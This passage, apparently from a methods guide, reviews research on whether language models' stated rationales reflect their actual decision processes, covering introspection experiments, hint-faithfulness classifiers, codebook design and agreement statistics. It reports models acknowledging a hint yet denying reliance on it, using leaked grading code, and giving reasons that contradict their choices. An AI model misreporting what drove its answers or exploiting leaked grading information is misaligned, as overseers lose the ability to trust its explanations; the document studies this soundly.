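| Also trained on accurate reports, trained-in preferences | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Trained on choices, preferences for new agents | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Also trained on accurate reports, preferences for new agents | 0.71 | 0.70 |

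The untrained models in the first row could not guess the weights, so common sense does not explain the result in the second row. Memorised answers do not explain the third row, because the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the agents and tested them on the other half. The last two rows are harder to interpret because the models relied on their existing preferences for new agents, and common sense could produce both a choice and a matching report.

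Even when the preferences were trained in, it is unclear how the models produced their reports. Plunkett and colleagues say that learning to choose by certain weights may also have given the models a tendency to state those weights, without any inspection of the decision process. How the reports are produced may not matter to someone who only wants correct ones, but it strongly affects whether they would stay correct when the decision process changes.

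Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined the internals of open-weight Qwen3 models trained to adopt new preferences. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. In the version they studied most closely, accurate reporting came late in training. After 1,000 steps, the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, ended up with reports that tended to run opposite to their choices, which the researchers can't explain. A model may therefore follow a rule closely without describing it accurately.

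As the reports improved, information about the preferences moved to earlier layers. The researchers suspect that the parts of the model that produce words could then use it. They also trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the same new character, so that both models chose well but only one reported accurately. For each model, they scored how much every trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two sets of scores. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. This suggests that accurate reports depend on some of the same components as the decisions. But the range of similarities in the two groups overlaps, so a low similarity can't show that a particular model's reports are wrong.

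Models seem less able to report preferences that they weren't deliberately trained to have. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with choices between hospitals described by six attributes. The attribute that the model gave as its reason matched the one inferred from its choices in 64.4% of cases for GPT-5 mini and 56.0% for Qwen3 14B. The inferred preferences correctly predicted 84.7% and 89.0% of new choices, respectively, so they were not just noise. When the stated and inferred attributes differed, removing or equalising the inferred one more often had the larger effect on the choice.

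All these experiments used choices between options with listed attributes, and the training studies asked the model to give a number for each attribute. A model that gives the right number when asked about ceiling height might still leave it out of a free-text rationale. The results also don't cover decisions that don't reduce to a weighted sum, such as refusing to harm anyone regardless of the benefit.

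### Planting a concept and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed a model's internal state directly. To get an activation pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently. The report had to come first because a model that had already mentioned the concept might have inferred the injection from its own odd choice of words.

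Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Claude models in public use gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions. Lindsey warns that other details in the replies, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", may be invented.

Another of his experiments bears more directly on rationales written after an answer. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called it an accident. When he also injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its account of its own action therefore depended partly on earlier internal states, not just on the transcript. The experiment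 also shows that such an account can be wrong, since the model had never chosen the word.

Researchers soon reproduced the detection result in open-weight models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B at several stages of training and after removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests.

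| Model and source | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
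| The same, before training as an assistant | about 40% | not comparable | 42.3% |

The "up to" figures are for the best-performing layer, which was not always the same for noticing an injection as for naming it. The control samples were small, so even with no false alarms in 30 trials, the true rate could be almost 10%. The last row shows why false alarms matter. A model that reports an injection equally often with and without one is not detecting injections.

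The most important result for anyone who collects rationales is that models can notice an injected concept without naming it correctly. Of Qwen3's wrong answers that named a specific concept, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but have little access to what it is, and fill in a common, concrete word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* likewise traced noticing and naming to largely separate mechanisms. *Latent Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that the models do detect content, but Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to mention it whether or not the model has detected it.

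Even the claim that models notice injected concepts is open to doubt. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injection in these trials too. When given a third answer option for manipulation through the prompt, they still couldn't tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. A general sensitivity to anything odd would explain this pattern. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used. They conclude that passing the original test does not establish introspection, but not that models lack it.

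A reasonable standard for introspection in the strong sense also requires evidence that the model represents its own state as a state, rather than merely reacting to it. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the change exceeds some threshold would be accurate without any such representation. A study of rationales only needs the stated reason to change when the real one does. The naming results are the relevant ones for that purpose, and they are poor. They also come from an artificial disturbance that doesn't occur in ordinary use, so the success rates can't be used to estimate how often a rationale is correct.

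### When a textbook reason is available

A ready-made account existed for the addition rationale but not for the reports about Macbeth's condos. Descriptions of school arithmetic are common in training data, so a model can produce one without access to its own calculation. No text describes how Macbeth weighs ceiling height, so an accurate report must draw on something the model learned from making his choices.

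Comparisons between models also give mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes work by Binder and colleagues in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model did after training on records of that behaviour. It also describes work by Song and colleagues on grammar, in which models' judgements about sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. This may be because models have learned much the same grammar, so each has little private information to report.

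Most decisions for which researchers collect rationales are like addition in that they have textbook reasons, such as fairness or retaliation, which a model could repeat without having used them. Accurate reports about random preferences are therefore weak evidence that a rationale that cites retaliation is faithful.

A researcher with an open-weight model could test this more directly by training it, through examples alone, to cooperate more in short games than in long ones. If the model then explained its cooperation in a one-round game by the risk of retaliation, it would be repeating the textbook account. If it reported the unusual rule, that would show it can report at least one rule it follows. Either result would apply only to the retrained model, since Atkinson and colleagues found that further training can greatly change how accurate a model's reports are with little change in its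 choices.

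## Turning rationales into labels

A researcher who wants to report how often a model cites retaliation, fairness, or a user's opinion needs a rule for deciding which rationales count as citing each one. A codebook is a written set of these rules, and a classifier applies them to each text.

### Mention and dependence

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gives an example in which two sensible codebooks would disagree about whether a rationale acknowledges a hint. The hint is that a professor favours answer B. The model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis of the chemical properties, it also arrives at B.

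The answer is yes if the label records mention of the professor's suggestion, but no if it records dependence, which here means that the text presents the suggestion as a reason. The text gives the chemistry as the reason and mentions the professor only as someone who agrees. Both labels describe the text correctly, but neither shows what the model relied on.

The right choice depends on the purpose. Someone screening outputs for outside influence may only need to know that the prompt contained a professor's opinion, so labeling mention is enough. Someone counting the reasons a model gives needs to label dependence, or the count will include opinions the model only noted in passing. When the hint changed the answer, the most interesting texts mention the professor's opinion but deny depending on it, because they probably misreport its role. Identifying these texts requires a codebook that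 records both properties.

Young measured how much the choice of classifier matters by running three of them on the same 10,276 influenced cases, from the 12 open-weight models in the hint study described earlier:

- A set of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- The same patterns, with a panel of three language models voting on the texts that matched none of them, found one in 82.6%.
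- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

The panel could only add cases to those the patterns had already matched, so at least nine-tenths of the second classifier's positive labels came from word matching. The next table compares that classifier with Sonnet.

| Hint | Cases | Patterns and panel | Sonnet | Only patterns and panel said yes | Only Sonnet said yes |
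|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |

Young also gives rates by hint type for the patterns alone, but they average about 82% over all cases. That conflicts with the overall rate of 74.4%, so one set of figures must be wrong.

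The gap is 43.4 percentage points for sycophancy hints and only 2.9 for grader hints. Young's explanation is that a model can politely acknowledge someone's opinion without presenting it as a reason, whereas it tends either to use leaked grading code openly or to ignore it. The classifiers still disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 grader-hint cases, almost a fifth, but the gap is small because their disagreements nearly cancelled out.

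Young attributes the gaps to the different definitions, not to measurement error. That seems right for sycophancy, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a text can't give a hint as a reason without referring to it in some way. If Sonnet were only applying a stricter definition, it would almost never assign a positive label where a good detector of mentions assigned a negative one. It did so in 722 cases, about a quarter of all the disagreements. In one example, a trace described answer D as the best fit for "the expected format". No pattern matched this, but Sonnet classified it as an allusion to the metadata hint. That could be careful reading or over-reading, and the study had no human labels to determine which.

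The classifiers used different models as well as different definitions, and the panel received at most 4,000 characters of each trace. To isolate the effect of the definition, a researcher could have the same judge apply both definitions to the full text of each trace.

The choice of classifier also changed which models were rated most candid. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the patterns and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth, at 71.9%, to third, at 81.0%. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but with only 12 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90.

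Qwen's two figures may both be accurate, since it may nearly always mention the hint but present it as a reason only two-thirds of the time. OLMo's two figures can't both be accurate, because its rate for dependence is higher than its rate for mention. Either the patterns and panel missed many of OLMo's references to the hint, or Sonnet identified references that weren't there.

Young recommends publishing the full classifier prompt, using at least two classifiers and reporting the range of results. Publishing the prompt is essential. The range is less helpful when the classifiers measure different things, because "69.7% to 82.6%" then looks like uncertainty about a single quantity. Defining mention and dependence separately and reporting a rate for each would be clearer. Expense is hardly an obstacle, since labelling the whole set with Sonnet cost $48.99.

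### The unit and the number of labels

A codebook must specify how much text each label covers. Labelling each sentence gives longer traces more weight and counts reasons that the model raised only to reject. For claims about decisions, the natural unit is all the text that accompanies one decision. The classifier can quote the sentence that supports each label.

Different kinds of decision need separate counts, because a pooled figure may not describe any of them accurately. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not. Each player then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into a shared pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Players in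 the group with sanctions also decided whom to reward or punish. The models gave reasons at each step. Among the models that cooperated most, moral considerations appeared in 0.4% of the rationales for choosing a group, 1.0% of those for contributing, and 35.2% of those for rewarding and punishing.

One rationale often contains several reasons, so a single label per text loses information. The direction-flipped audit by Blandfort and colleagues shows a fuller scheme. For the rescue task, a judge read the reasoning traces with a list of 17 codes:

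| Type of reason | Codes |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | Saving more lives; remaining years of life; quality of life |
| Equality and social role | Equal moral worth; avoiding discrimination; priority for the disadvantaged; contribution to society |
| Social and outside sources | Surveys or experts; social norms; compassion; group identity |
| Ways of settling the choice | Resisting an influence; choosing arbitrarily; complying with the task; intuition; using information from the prompt |
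| Remainder | Other |

The judge gave every code one of three statuses: not mentioned, mentioned but not clearly acted on, or claimed as the basis of the decision. It then named one primary rationale, which was either the code that most drove the decision or "none".

This scheme records mention and dependence in one pass, and the two can differ widely. Duty appeared in about 50% of DeepSeek V3.2's traces on everyday moral dilemmas, but it was the primary rationale in about 14% of traces without a cue. A researcher who asked only whether the model "uses" duty could report either figure.

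The middle status is less satisfactory, because it combines reasons the model considered and dismissed with reasons it never resolved. Anyone studying which considerations a model rejects would have to separate the two. Naming a primary rationale can also impose a ranking the text doesn't contain, as when a trace describes one group as both larger and younger.

Allowing several labels per rationale also makes percentages ambiguous. If 100 rationales all cite harm and 50 of them also cite respect, harm appears in 100% of the rationales but makes up only 67% of the labels. A report has to state whether its percentages are shares of rationales or of labels.

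### Definitions and borderline cases

A definition such as "the text gives the remaining rounds as a reason" seems clear until someone applies it. Examples near the boundary do more than a longer definition would. For the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a codebook might include these invented cases:

| Rationale | Mentions later rounds | Presents them as a reason | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If I defect now, I lose nine rounds of cooperation." | Yes | Yes | A clear case |
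| "Nine rounds remain, but I cooperate because it is fair." | Yes | No | The text gives another reason |
| "Cooperation pays off in the long run." | Yes | Yes | "Long run" counts as later rounds |
| "I want to build trust." | No | No | Do not supply the missing step |
| "This is round one of ten. I cooperate." | Yes | Unclear | Stating a fact is not giving a reason, but the order may imply one |

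Another researcher might reasonably treat "build trust" as a reference to later rounds, but it matters more that the decision is written down and every labeller follows it. The audit put such a rule in a separate prompt, which asked how each trace dealt with a cue such as a survey. A trace that discussed people's preferences in general did not count as mentioning the survey unless it clearly referred to it.

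The 17 codes needed more such rules. If a trace cites a survey as evidence that most people would save the young, three codes could apply: surveys or experts, social norms, and information from the prompt. Since only one can be primary, the totals for all three depend on which one the judge chooses. A codebook can avoid this by merging overlapping codes or stating which takes precedence.

Two lists of labels for economic games show how much definitions can shape the findings. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used 15 strategies in four groups: economic reasoning, social cooperation, risk management, and control and strategy. GPT-4o could assign several strategies to one text. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, adapted this approach to games in which they told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%.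 Their judge checked each trace for 17 justifications.

The lists define self-interest differently. The first has "payoff maximization", which applies whenever the stated reason for a decision is a belief that it will increase future payoffs. The second has "individual utility maximization", the pursuit of the highest personal payoff "with little regard for the payoffs of other players". In the public goods game, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that it wanted to maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This rationale fits the first definition but probably not the second.

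The broad definition of payoff maximization didn't distinguish the two groups of rationales because it fit nearly all of them. GPT-4o found payoff maximization in 94.2% of the rationales from models that grew more cooperative and in 94.5% of those from the model that increasingly defected.

Other codes separated the models partly because they described what the models did. Cooperative arguments appeared in 91.5% of the cooperative models' rationales for contributions and 28.1% of the defecting model's. Free-riding arguments appeared in 0.1% and 28.3%, respectively. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues connect the pro-social reasoning to successful cooperation, but some of the difference follows from their definitions. They defined free-riding as deliberately minimising contributions to benefit from others' efforts, which a model that contributes all its tokens can hardly do, and they grouped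 the models by how their contributions changed over time. Also, o1-mini is the only model they name as increasingly defecting, and its rationales may differ from the others' for reasons unrelated to defection.

The second list adds codes for what a model assumes about the other player. These cover whether the trace treats the two decisions as independent, correlated or causally linked, and whether it uses "superrationality", the argument that players in the same position will probably reach the same decision. Kundu and colleagues found that individual utility maximization was important for every model, while concern for total welfare was mostly absent. Superrationality became more common as the stated similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of traces. According to the traces, the models cooperated largely because they expected to gain from it. The first list has no code for linked decisions,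 so many of these traces would probably have been labeled as payoff maximization, hiding what changed with similarity.

Codes that draw finer distinctions need borderline examples that show those distinctions. One trace from Claude Haiku 4.5 includes an "80% probability the other player independently reaches the same conclusion". This could be coded as a correlated decision or as superrationality, but a careless judge might code it as independent decisions because of the word "independently".

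### "Other" and "unclear"

"Other" is the label for a clear reason that isn't on the list, while "unclear" is for a text whose reason the labeller can't identify. Kundu and colleagues put both under "Others", which includes reasoning "too vague to be categorized". If that category grew large, nobody could tell whether the list was incomplete or the models' reasons were vague. A missing reason calls for a new code, while vague texts call for a clearer definition or a statement in the report that the rationales give little information.

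The audit shows that a list of codes can fit new material badly. When Blandfort and colleagues moved from rescue choices to the social-stereotype questions of BBQ and the everyday conflicts of DailyDilemmas, they added six codes: general costs and benefits, duty, preventing harm, honesty, obeying the law, and self-interest. On DailyDilemmas, four of these accounted for 88% of the primary rationales in traces without a cue, which the original 17 codes would have missed. On BBQ, even the longer list left 25% of traces without a cue under "other", and another 43% under complying with the task.

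A judge with no "unclear" option will guess when a rationale is unclear, and the guess will look like any other label in the totals. Cases labeled "unclear" should stay in the denominator, because dropping them would make the other reasons look more common than they are.

### What the classifier sees

A classifier needs enough context to label a rationale. For example, "I'd go with A, since it helps more people" is hard to label without knowing what A is. The audit's judge received both options, the reasoning trace and the model's final choice. Including the final choice can bias the label.

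Suppose a model must save either five rich people or four poor people, and its trace reads: "Five lives are more than four. On the other hand, poor people have often had fewer chances." The trace doesn't show which consideration decided the choice, so the primary rationale should be "none". But a judge told that the model saved the four poor people can easily infer that the reason was priority for the disadvantaged, and a judge told that it saved the five could infer from the same words that the reason was the number of lives. The label would then record the judge's theory of the decision. A later finding that stated reasons match choices would be partly circular, because the judge had used the choices to identify the reasons.

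As a safeguard, the audit's prompt included an instruction for the judge to record the model's claimed basis for its choice, even if the choice was inconsistent with that claim. A researcher can test how well such an instruction works by labeling a sample three times, once with the choice hidden, once with the true choice shown and once with a false one. If the labels change with the false choice, the judge is inferring reasons from it. The simplest remedy is to show the judge the options but not the choice.

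Traces often end with the choice, so hiding the choice may also require cutting the last sentence. Even that may not be enough. The classifier in *Corrupted by Reasoning* received only the reasoning text, but a sentence such as "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff" contains both the action and the reason.

Some of the audit's labels did contradict the choice. Blandfort and colleagues looked at traces in which a model, without any cue, had saved the smaller group even though the other had at least two more people. The most common primary rationale was remaining years of life, at 28.0%. Priority for the disadvantaged and saving more lives each accounted for 11.4%, though the latter is a reason for the opposite choice. Of the 38 contradictory traces, 36 came from DeepSeek V3.2 and two from Llama 3.3 70B. Blandfort and colleagues think DeepSeek mixed up the options, sometimes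 giving reasons for one but picking the other.

These labels suggest that the judge did not always adjust the reason to match the choice it was shown. If the explanation is right, they also describe the text correctly. The stated reason may even have driven the decision, and the model may have erred only in turning its conclusion into an answer letter. The labels do not show that concern for saving lives leads DeepSeek to save fewer people, or that the stated reason was a pretence.

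An extra field in the codebook would help to distinguish these cases. The classifier would note which option the text argues for, without seeing the recorded choice. If the text argues for the larger group but the recorded choice is the smaller one, either the model's final answer contradicted its argument or the parser misread that answer. If the text argues for the smaller group because that "saves more lives", either the reasoning is confused or the classifier misread it.

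The 11.4% is a share of the choices to save the smaller group, so it overstates how often models confuse the options overall. With reasoning, the models saved the larger group about 97% of the time, and because choices of the smaller group were rare, mistakes made up an unusually large share of them. If three choices in 100 go to the smaller group and a ninth of those are mistakes, only about one decision in 300 is affected. Anyone who selects surprising decisions and then studies the reasons for them will collect errors in the same way. Because the results pool several models, the percentages also partly reflect which models were in the sample. Of the 38 traces that cited priority for the disadvantaged, 27 came from GPT-5.2.

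### What moral categories measure

Researchers sometimes take their categories from a theory, such as Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Its six stages run from avoiding punishment, through social expectations and rules, to abstract ethical principles. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had language models assign a stage to more than 600 responses that 13 models gave to six moral dilemmas. The judge models placed 86% of the responses in stages 5 and 6 and 10% in stage 4. Among people, about 20% fall in stages 5 and 6 and about half in stage 4. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

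Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development behind it. The labels alone can't show that this development is missing. The definition of a high stage refers to principles such as human dignity and universal rights, so a judge assigns that stage to a text about them whether the model reasoned from them or only imitated the language.

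Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what developers train models to say, and that the judges, with similar training, may respond to the same rhetoric. They present ventriloquism as a hypothesis that would need evidence from inside the models. Their three judges gave average stages between 5.35 and 5.47, but similar averages don't show that the judges agreed on individual responses or that a trained person would agree with them.

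The researchers put more weight on a mismatch between words and actions. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. But assigning a stage to a choice is difficult, because Kohlberg scored people's reasons and not their verdicts. In his best-known dilemma, a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife, and people can defend either answer with reasons from very different stages. The mismatch may therefore come from how the researchers classified the actions. The contradiction in the rescue task is easier to interpret, because the aim of saving more lives favors one option.

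*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people more directly. Three people and seven models judged each of 500 short scenarios, and for three of the five types of scenario they also chose their reasons from fixed lists. For an action they considered wrong, they could select any of ten principles, such as harm, honesty, promise-keeping, justice and respect. For questions about fair treatment, they chose a single reason. Because the models chose their own categories, no second classifier could mislabel their texts, but the models may have chosen reasons from the lists that they would not have given unprompted.

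The three leading commercial models matched the human majority's verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. Their reasons matched less well. Where several principles were possible, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections as

overlap = principles in both selections ÷ principles in either selection

If a person selects harm and respect, and a model selects harm and justice, they share one of the three principles selected, so the overlap is 0.33. For single-choice questions, the measure was the share of pairs that agreed.

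| Reasons compared | Between people | Between leading models | Between people and all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for wrong actions (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles for excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Status of an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reasons about justice (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

An overlap of 0.350 between a model and a person need not mean a deep moral difference, since two people reached only 0.420. Most of the shortfall from perfect overlap also occurs between people. In all four rows, models matched people less well than people matched each other, but only by 0.03 to 0.10. At least as striking, the leading models agreed with one another more than people did.

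The results support a modest version of the title's claim, since the same verdict can come with different stated reasons. Machidon and colleagues call these reasons "expressed moral grounds" and say that they are not evidence of what caused the models' outputs. The term also accurately describes what the Kohlberg stages measure.

### Testing the codebook on new texts

Blandfort and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 draft their codebook from an earlier round of labelling without fixed categories, then revised it until it covered most of the rationales in the traces. Starting from the data is sensible, because a codebook written from theory alone can omit what the models actually write. But a codebook will fit the texts used to revise it and may fit other texts less well, as the six extra codes for BBQ and DailyDilemmas show.

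A researcher should therefore set some rationales aside before writing the codebook, finish the definitions using the rest, and only then label the held-out texts. Holding out whole scenarios is better than holding out random rationales, because fifty responses to one prompt may be nearly identical and a random split would put some on each side. If the study will compare models, the held-out set should include rationales from each, since a phrase list that works for Qwen may miss OLMo's wording. It should also contain enough rationales for rare choices, where confused traces are most likely.

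In the held-out texts, a large share of "other" labels suggests that a code is missing. Two codes that nearly always appear together there may need to be merged or more clearly distinguished. The researcher should also read a sample of the texts to which the classifier did not assign a given code, because checking only the positive labels won't find mentions that the classifier missed.

If these checks lead the researcher to change the definitions, the held-out texts become part of the development set, and the next test needs new ones. The researcher also has to relabel the earlier texts with the final definitions. Otherwise, a difference between two models could come from labeling their rationales under different versions of the definitions.

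## Calculating agreement between two sets of labels

Percent agreement is the simplest way to compare two labellers that have applied the same codebook to the same texts. It is the share of texts to which both gave the same label. A labeller can be a person, a language model or a list of text patterns. Agreement measures only reliability, since two labellers can agree on a wrong label.

Percent agreement can be high even if one labeller's answers contain no information. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a page from a statistics textbook, gives a made-up example in which observer A answers yes for 20 of 100 subjects. Observer B also answers yes for 20, including ten of the subjects A chose, and observer C answers no for everyone. B and C each agree with A on 80 subjects.

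### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect if the two sets of labels were unrelated. If the labellers answer yes for shares p₁ and p₂ of the texts, unrelated labels would match with probability

pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the labellers cover:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement. Kappa is 1 when the labels always match, 0 when they match as often as unrelated labels would, and negative when they match less often than that. For A and B, the expected agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. For A and C, the expected agreement is 0.80, the same as the observed agreement, and kappa is 0.

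Young published the counts needed to calculate kappa for two of the classifiers in the hint study. One combined text patterns with a panel of language models, called "the panel" here, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4. For sycophancy hints, they answered the question of whether the rationale acknowledged the hint as follows:

| | Sonnet: yes | Sonnet: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: yes | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
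| Panel: no | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The panel and Sonnet both answered yes for 1,095 texts and both answered no for 54, so they agreed on 1,149 of the 2,034 texts, or 56.5%. The panel answered yes for 97.2% and Sonnet for 53.9%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 ≈ 0.537. Kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06.

### When one labeller is stricter

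A kappa of 0.06 looks as if the two sets of labels had almost nothing to do with each other. But the totals in the table rule out a much higher value. The panel answered yes 881 more times than Sonnet, so they had to disagree on at least 881 texts. With those totals they could have agreed on at most 1,153 texts, or 56.7%, and the largest possible kappa is

(0.567 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

The observed value is almost at this maximum. Nearly all the disagreement comes from Sonnet's stricter standard, and only two texts go against that pattern. One would expect this if the panel detected mentions and Sonnet picked out only those that the text presented as reasons.

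The evidence that the classifiers would put the texts in the same order comes from only the 56 texts that the panel rejected, so it is weaker than the total of 2,034 suggests. Sonnet accepted two of those 56, but would have accepted about 30 if the labels were unrelated. The table doesn't show how the panel would rank the 1,978 texts it accepted, so we can't tell from it whether the panel's models would agree with Sonnet about which of those texts present the professor's opinion as a reason.

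For consistency hints, kappa is also very low, at 0.11, but it could have been as high as 0.40 given how often each classifier answered yes. The difference in strictness explains 215 of the 319 disagreements. The other 104 would disappear if the labels matched as well as those yes totals allow. They reflect disagreement about which texts acknowledge the hint, so making the classifiers equally strict might not remove them.

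It is better to report kappa's maximum next to kappa than to divide kappa by it, as some researchers do. For sycophancy hints, dividing would give 0.93, which looks like excellent agreement even though the two classifiers gave different labels to 44% of the texts. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), which compared agreement statistics on a million two-by-two tables, also found that dividing by the maximum seemed to make kappa behave worse.

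### Testing for a difference in rates

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, treat two questions separately: whether observers use the categories equally often, and whether they agree on individual cases. McNemar's test addresses the first question for labels with two values. It uses only the disagreements. If b texts got a yes from the first labeller alone and c from the second alone, the statistic is

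χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If the two labellers had the same underlying rate of yes answers, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. For sycophancy hints, the statistic is 881² ÷ 885 ≈ 877. When b + c is below about 25, an exact binomial test is safer.

Young's McNemar tests show that the classifiers assign the label at different rates. Young describes them less precisely, as confirming that the disagreements are not due to chance. If two labellers disagreed on 600 texts, 300 in each direction, the McNemar statistic would be zero.

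The statistic also grows with the number of texts. For grader hints, the panel alone answered yes 313 times and Sonnet alone 230 times, which gives 12.7 and is clearly significant. A sample of 100 texts with the same proportions would give about 0.4, which is not significant. The difference between the two yes rates is more informative. Over the 2,829 grader cases, it is 2.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 4.5. A difference of that size probably wouldn't matter to a researcher comparing two models that are 20 points apart, but it would matter if the models were only two points apart.

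### How prevalence affects kappa

Kappa also depends on prevalence, meaning how common a label is. The counts for two more hints show the effect:

| Hint | Both yes | Only panel yes | Only Sonnet yes | Both no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical information | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 82.3% | 0.35 |
| Grader | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 80.8% | 0.42 |

The classifiers agreed more often on the unethical-information hints than on the grader hints, but kappa is lower because more of that agreement would be expected by chance. They answered yes 88% and 79% of the time for unethical-information hints, against 81% and 78% for grader hints. Unrelated labels with these yes rates would agree 72.5% of the time for unethical-information hints and 67.0% for grader hints. Kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the classifiers reached, which was 9.7 of 27.5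 points for unethical-information hints and 13.8 of 33.0 for grader hints.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose two labellers each correctly label 90% of the yes texts and 90% of the no texts, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of texts however common the reason is, but kappa will be 0.64 if half the texts cite the reason and 0.25 if 5% do. So a researcher who finds a higher kappa for "payoff maximization" than for "superrationality" can't conclude from this that the first code is more clearly defined. For the same reason, a sample chosen to contain equal numbers of yes and no texts will usually give a higher kappa than a random sample in which one label is rare.

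Kappa is 0 whenever one labeller gives every text the same label and the other does not. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used two annotators to check the steps of an automated analysis, reports this result for some subsets. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for one attribute on which two raters agreed in 13 of 14 cases, and for another on which they agreed in all 14. For the second attribute, every score must have been the same, which makes the expected agreement 1 and the formula 0 ÷ 0. Kappa is then undefined, and the reported 0.00 is only a convention.

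### The dispute over AC1

Chance agreement can't be observed directly. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that every statistic that corrects for it estimates it from a model of how labellers would have assigned the labels without the agreement of interest, and that different models give different baselines.

Gwet's *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) proposed a new baseline because kappa can be low even when agreement is high, a paradox that Cicchetti and Feinstein had noted in 1990. In Gwet's example, two raters judge whether 125 people have a trait. Both answer yes for 118, they disagree about seven, and they never both answer no. They agree on 94.4% of people, but kappa is about −0.02, which Gwet considers contrary to intuition.

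His diagnosis is that kappa calculates chance agreement as if every rating could be a guess, when raters guess only if they don't know the answer. His own statistic, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a baseline built in two steps:

1. If at least one rater guesses, and guesses yes or no with equal probability, the raters agree half the time.
2. The probability that someone guesses is unknown, so Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' yes rates. This equals 1 when the labels split evenly and approaches 0 as one label takes over.

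Multiplying the two gives

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

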